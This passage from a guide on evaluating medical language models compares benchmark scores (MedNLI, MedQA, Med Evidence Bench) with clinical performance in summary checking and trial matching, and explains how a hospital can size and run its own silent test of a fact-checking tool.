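A tester may still want to run McNemar's test on the surviving models, and 1,422 pairs may be enough to detect significant differences. But a significant result shows only that one model matches MedNLI's labels more often. The leading models score within the 85% to 92% range estimated earlier for excellent medical judgement. In that range, a two-point lead could come from better medical judgement or from a closer match to the doctors' habits, so a clinic shouldn't choose a model based on it.

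## Check the model on the clinical work itself

After using MedNLI to rule out weak models, a clinic still has to test the rest on its own documents. Researchers have rarely measured whether benchmark scores predict performance on such documents, and the few results so far suggest that the scores are a poor guide to choosing a model.

### Do benchmark scores predict clinical performance?

The most direct test, by Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, used MedQA, the set of medical licensing exam questions. For each question, they found ten hospital notes in which a doctor had written the answer, a drug or diagnosis, in the plan for a patient. They compared seven models' accuracy on the questions and on the matching patients. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

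| Model | MedQA | Matching patients | Patients whose question the model got right | Patients whose question it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
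| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The correlation between the first two columns is about −0.06, so the exam scores are almost no help in predicting which of these models did best on patients. With only seven models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. GPT-4 also often gave no answer on the real notes, which makes its score hard to interpret.

Alaa and colleagues also conclude that answering a question correctly barely predicts success on the matching patients, because accuracy on those patients was only 1 to 14 points above the model's overall accuracy. But the overall figure includes the same patients. For four of the seven models, accuracy on the matching patients was at least 27 points higher than on the patients in the last column, so the exam does help show which topics a model can handle. Even on those topics, the seven models, all now old,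 were right about only 29% to 56% of patients, perhaps partly because the exam offers a list of answers and a patient's record doesn't.

MedQA doesn't test inference, but one study tried a MedNLI model on a related task. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a system that adds citations to medical answers, and they needed a model to judge whether the cited abstracts supported each statement. They compared eight models with medical doctors on whether all the citations together fully support the statement, and on whether each citation alone supports it fully, partly or not at all. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the doctors for four of the models.

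| | All citations together | Each citation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with each other | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive, fine-tuned on MedNLI | 0.26 | 0.19 |

If the two possible answers to the first question were equally common, a kappa of 0.26 would mean that SciFive agreed with the doctors on about 63% of statements, while the doctors agreed with each other on about 92%. SciFive gets about 87% of MedNLI right.

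The low kappa may have little to do with medical knowledge. SciFive had learned to judge single sentences, but here it had to read whole abstracts. The rules also differed. The study's doctors could call a statement fully supported only if the abstracts explicitly covered all its key terms, whereas MedNLI's doctors filled gaps from their own knowledge. A tester can give a prompted model the new rule, but a fine-tuned classifier keeps applying the one it learned in training. The study also used research abstracts, so the result may not hold for patients' notes.

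The same paper has a more favourable result for NLI models. When Wang and colleagues used a small medical NLI model to choose among retrieved abstracts, the share of citations that supported their statement rose from 47.7% to 55.1%, by automatic scoring. A language model reached 61.0% at a higher cost.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, the largest recent comparison. The benchmark tests models at three levels and scores each model by the share of available points it earns. A reply with a safety-critical error earns no points.

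| Level | What the model receives | Items | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a guideline | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | A clinical question with the facts needed to answer it | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | A patient's full laboratory report, with the problem left unstated | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

At most seven questions separated the models on guideline knowledge, so that level can't rank them. The other two levels produced different rankings from each other. Qwen3.8-Max fell from third on the standardised scenarios to ninth on the real-world ones, while OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, rose from seventh to first. The rank correlation was 0.19, but its 95% interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73, so the two rankings could be fairly similar.

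On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for noticing the relevant findings but only about 17% of those for matching the findings to evidence. They lost some of the evidence points because the scoring required replies to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. The levels also differ in content and format, so the fall in scores doesn't measure difficulty alone. All the material was in Chinese. No physicians took the test, so we don't know what a good score would be.

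### Checking summaries against the record

Studies of clinical work are more useful to a clinic than correlations between tests. Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact, the summary checker described earlier, on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and other doctors settled the cases where no label had a majority. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's best set-ups matched the agreed label for 88.8% of short claims and 92.7% of full sentences.

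VeriFact was probably somewhat worse than a clinician on short claims and about as good on sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician, because two clinicians agreed with each other on only 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences. But they compared VeriFact with a consensus and the clinicians with one another. If each clinician matches the consensus with probability q, and their errors rarely coincide, two of them will agree about q² of the time. That puts q at about 94% for claims and 92% for sentences. VeriFact's best figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 72 set-ups on the same statements.

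Agreement also says little about how many errors a checker catches, because most claims are supported.

VeriFact's results also depended heavily on finding the evidence, a step that MedNLI leaves out. With one of the best set-ups, agreement on short claims rose from 70.9% to 88.8% when the system retrieved fifty facts from the record instead of five. The order of the facts could matter too. One claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The record mentioned the mix-up, but the doctors blamed an infection. VeriFact rejected the claim when it listed the facts by relevance and accepted it when it listed the same facts by date.

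On summaries written by doctors, agreement fell to 64.9% for claims and 66.8% for sentences. The doctors had seen other notes and spoken to the patients, so they included facts that the available record didn't contain. VeriFact tended to label these facts Not Supported, while the clinicians labeled them Not Addressed. Merging the two labels raised agreement to about 79%. A hospital whose doctors edit machine-written drafts should expect agreement to fall in the same way.

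VeriFact checks only what the summary contains, so it can't detect omissions such as a missing drug allergy. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) describes a method that reverses the task, making the summary the premise and a key fact the hypothesis. Clinicians list the key facts for a patient, and several language models vote on whether the summary includes each one. The models' kappa with the majority of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Because clinicians have to write the key facts for every patient, the method is better suited to testing a summary-writing system than to checking every discharge.

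### Matching patients to trials

The best evidence from live use concerns TrialGPT 2.0, a system that ranks clinical trials for a patient. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested it on past cases. Clinicians at four centres reviewed up to ten of its top suggestions per patient and considered 83% worth recommending.

At a fifth centre, clinicians rated all nine available trials for each of 100 patients, so recall can be calculated for each label.

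| Clinicians' rating | Patient-trial pairs | Same rating from the system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly recommended | 118 | 103 | 87.3% |
| Possible match | 59 | 27 | 45.8% |
| Low fit | 723 | 671 | 92.8% |

Overall agreement was 89.0%, but a program that always answered "low fit" would have reached 80.3%. The system was weakest on the middle category, where information is often missing.

Clinicians also worked faster with the system's output, taking 58 seconds instead of 130 to rate a patient's nine trials, not counting the time spent reading about the patient. They rated an unsuitable trial "highly recommended" once with the system and 14 times without it. The opposite error rose from two cases without the system to four with it, too few to mean much. Each reference label combined an independent rating with one assisted and one unassisted rating, so the assisted and unassisted ratings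 were compared partly with themselves and probably look more accurate than they were.

From February to July 2026, a hospital's tumour board used the system on 27 live cases. The system and the usual reviewers searched for trials separately, and the board then chose from both lists. The system made 339 suggestions. The board selected 45 of them, judged another 282 suitable on paper but not worth pursuing, and found 12 ineligible. Precision was 13% if only the suggestions the board selected count as correct, and 96% if all those for which the patient was eligible count. Neither figure can be compared with the earlier 83%, which covered only top-ranked suggestions and didn't require a board to choose among them.

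Recall also depends on how it is defined. The system found 45 of the 54 trials the board selected, or 83%, but those 54 include only trials that the system or the reviewers had found. Of the 17 selected trials that the reviewers found themselves, the system found 8, or 47%. The reviewers found only 8 of the system's 45. Each search missed much of what the other found, and using both raised the number of patients with at least one recommended trial from 11 to 21. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether any of these patients enrolled.

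In three cases, the board selected only trials that the system had missed. One patient was ineligible on a literal reading, because the trial was for previously untreated patients and the record showed earlier chemotherapy. The clinicians recognised that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumours for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself was effectively untreated. The system's reading could easily have counted as correct under an NLI answer key.

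Such live tests are still uncommon. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) lists access to large enough real-world datasets among the main obstacles.

### The case for cheap public benchmarks

Alaa and colleagues want to keep public benchmarks. Anyone can run one and reproduce the result, whereas most researchers can't install a model in a hospital, and many hospitals are reluctant to share records. Clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling VeriFact, or about 2.4 minutes per label, while running MedNLI takes none of their time. If a benchmark eliminates half the candidate models, the local test takes less work.

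That saving is worthwhile only if the eliminated models would have failed in the clinic. A hospital that kept the top three MedQA models in Alaa and colleagues' table would have discarded Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two best on real patients. A minimum MedQA score of 0.50 would have removed only Orpomed, the worst on real patients. This is one small set of old models, but it supports using a benchmark with a low minimum score to rule models out, rather than using it to choose the best one.

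Many benchmarks also omit information that a clinic needs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 34% measured only one quality, such as accuracy, and 88% did nothing about contamination.

Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. This requires many models, because even ten are too few to tell whether two rankings agree, as Zhao and colleagues' interval shows. Comparing results topic by topic, as in the MedQA study, gets more information from each model.

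### Plan a local test

The first step is to define the decision the model will support, because that determines which errors count. For example, a checker might flag claims in a summary so that a doctor can decide whether to correct them. A miss is a contradiction that reaches the doctor without a flag. If the checker also flags claims that the record doesn't address, a contradiction labelled "neutral" still gets flagged, so it isn't a miss.

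The hospital should then collect every summary from a fixed period, including those from nights, weekends and small wards, because hand-picked cases tend to be clearer than usual ones. Two clinicians label the claims independently without seeing the tool's answers, and a third settles disagreements. The third clinician will have many to settle, since clinicians in the VeriFact study often disagreed about unsupported claims.

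Errors may be too rare for a simple random sample to contain enough of them. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 machine-written summaries accurate. At that rate, a hospital would have to read about 1,500 summaries to find 100 faulty ones. It can save work by labelling every flagged claim but only a sample of the others, then weighting the results to account for the sampling.

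In this invented example, the tool checks 10,000 claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 500 | 9,500 |
| Claims labelled | 500 | 1,000 |
| Contradictions found | 150 | 3 |
| Weight of each labelled claim | 1 | 9.5 |
| Estimated contradictions | 150 | 28.5 |

Precision is 150/500, or 30%. Recall is 150/178.5, or 84%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 150/153, or 98%. The weighted estimate is still rough, because it is based on three missed contradictions. True recall could be anywhere from about 64% to 96%.

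### Decide how many contradictions are enough

The hospital should set its limits on misses and false alarms before the test, based on the consequences discussed earlier. The limit on misses usually determines how many cases the test needs.

Suppose the clinicians find 100 contradictions in a random sample of claims, and the tool catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be about 3%. If the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses among n contradictions is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest m that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

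m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. For n = 100, the exact figure is 2.95%. The table lists how many contradictions a test must include to establish, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below a given limit.

| Misses in the test | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
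| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

These figures are valid only if the clinicians found the contradictions without the tool's help. The 150 flagged contradictions in the earlier example can't be included, because the tool caught all of them. The errors must also be independent, so the contradictions should come from many different summaries.

If 2% of claims are contradictions, finding 100 of them takes about 5,000 claims. VeriFact's machine-written summaries typically contained 28 short claims, so 5,000 claims is about 180 summaries. At 2.4 minutes per label, two clinicians would need about 400 hours in total to label them. A hospital that can't spare that time could accept an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate, which requires about 3,000 claims if the tool misses no contradictions. It should then report a miss rate below 5%, even though the tool caught every contradiction in the sample.

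### Run the tool silently, then keep checking it

During the test, the tool should run on live records with its answers hidden from staff. If doctors saw the flags, they would correct the summaries, and the hospital could no longer tell which errors they would have found without the tool. Using live records also reveals practical problems that don't show up with a prepared file, such as notes that arrive after the summary.

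If the tool stays within the limits, the hospital can show the flags to a few doctors and measure how they respond. Doctors who see too many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones. Fang and colleagues' design works well here, with two clinicians reviewing the same cases, each with the tool's help on a different half. Other clinicians who haven't seen the tool's output should supply the correct labels.

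The hospital should repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the format of the notes changes. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini in their radiology checker, precision fell from 16% to 8%. With o3, precision was 13% and 11% on two other collections of reports.

Slow changes are harder to detect. In the invented example, 0.3% of unflagged claims were missed contradictions. Clinicians who labelled 200 unflagged claims a month would find fewer than one miss a month on average, and might need a year to notice that the rate had doubled. The hospital may notice a problem sooner by tracking the number of flags and the share that doctors accept. But a drop in flags could mean that the summaries have improved or that the tool is missing more errors, so the hospital still needs to label some unflagged claims every month.
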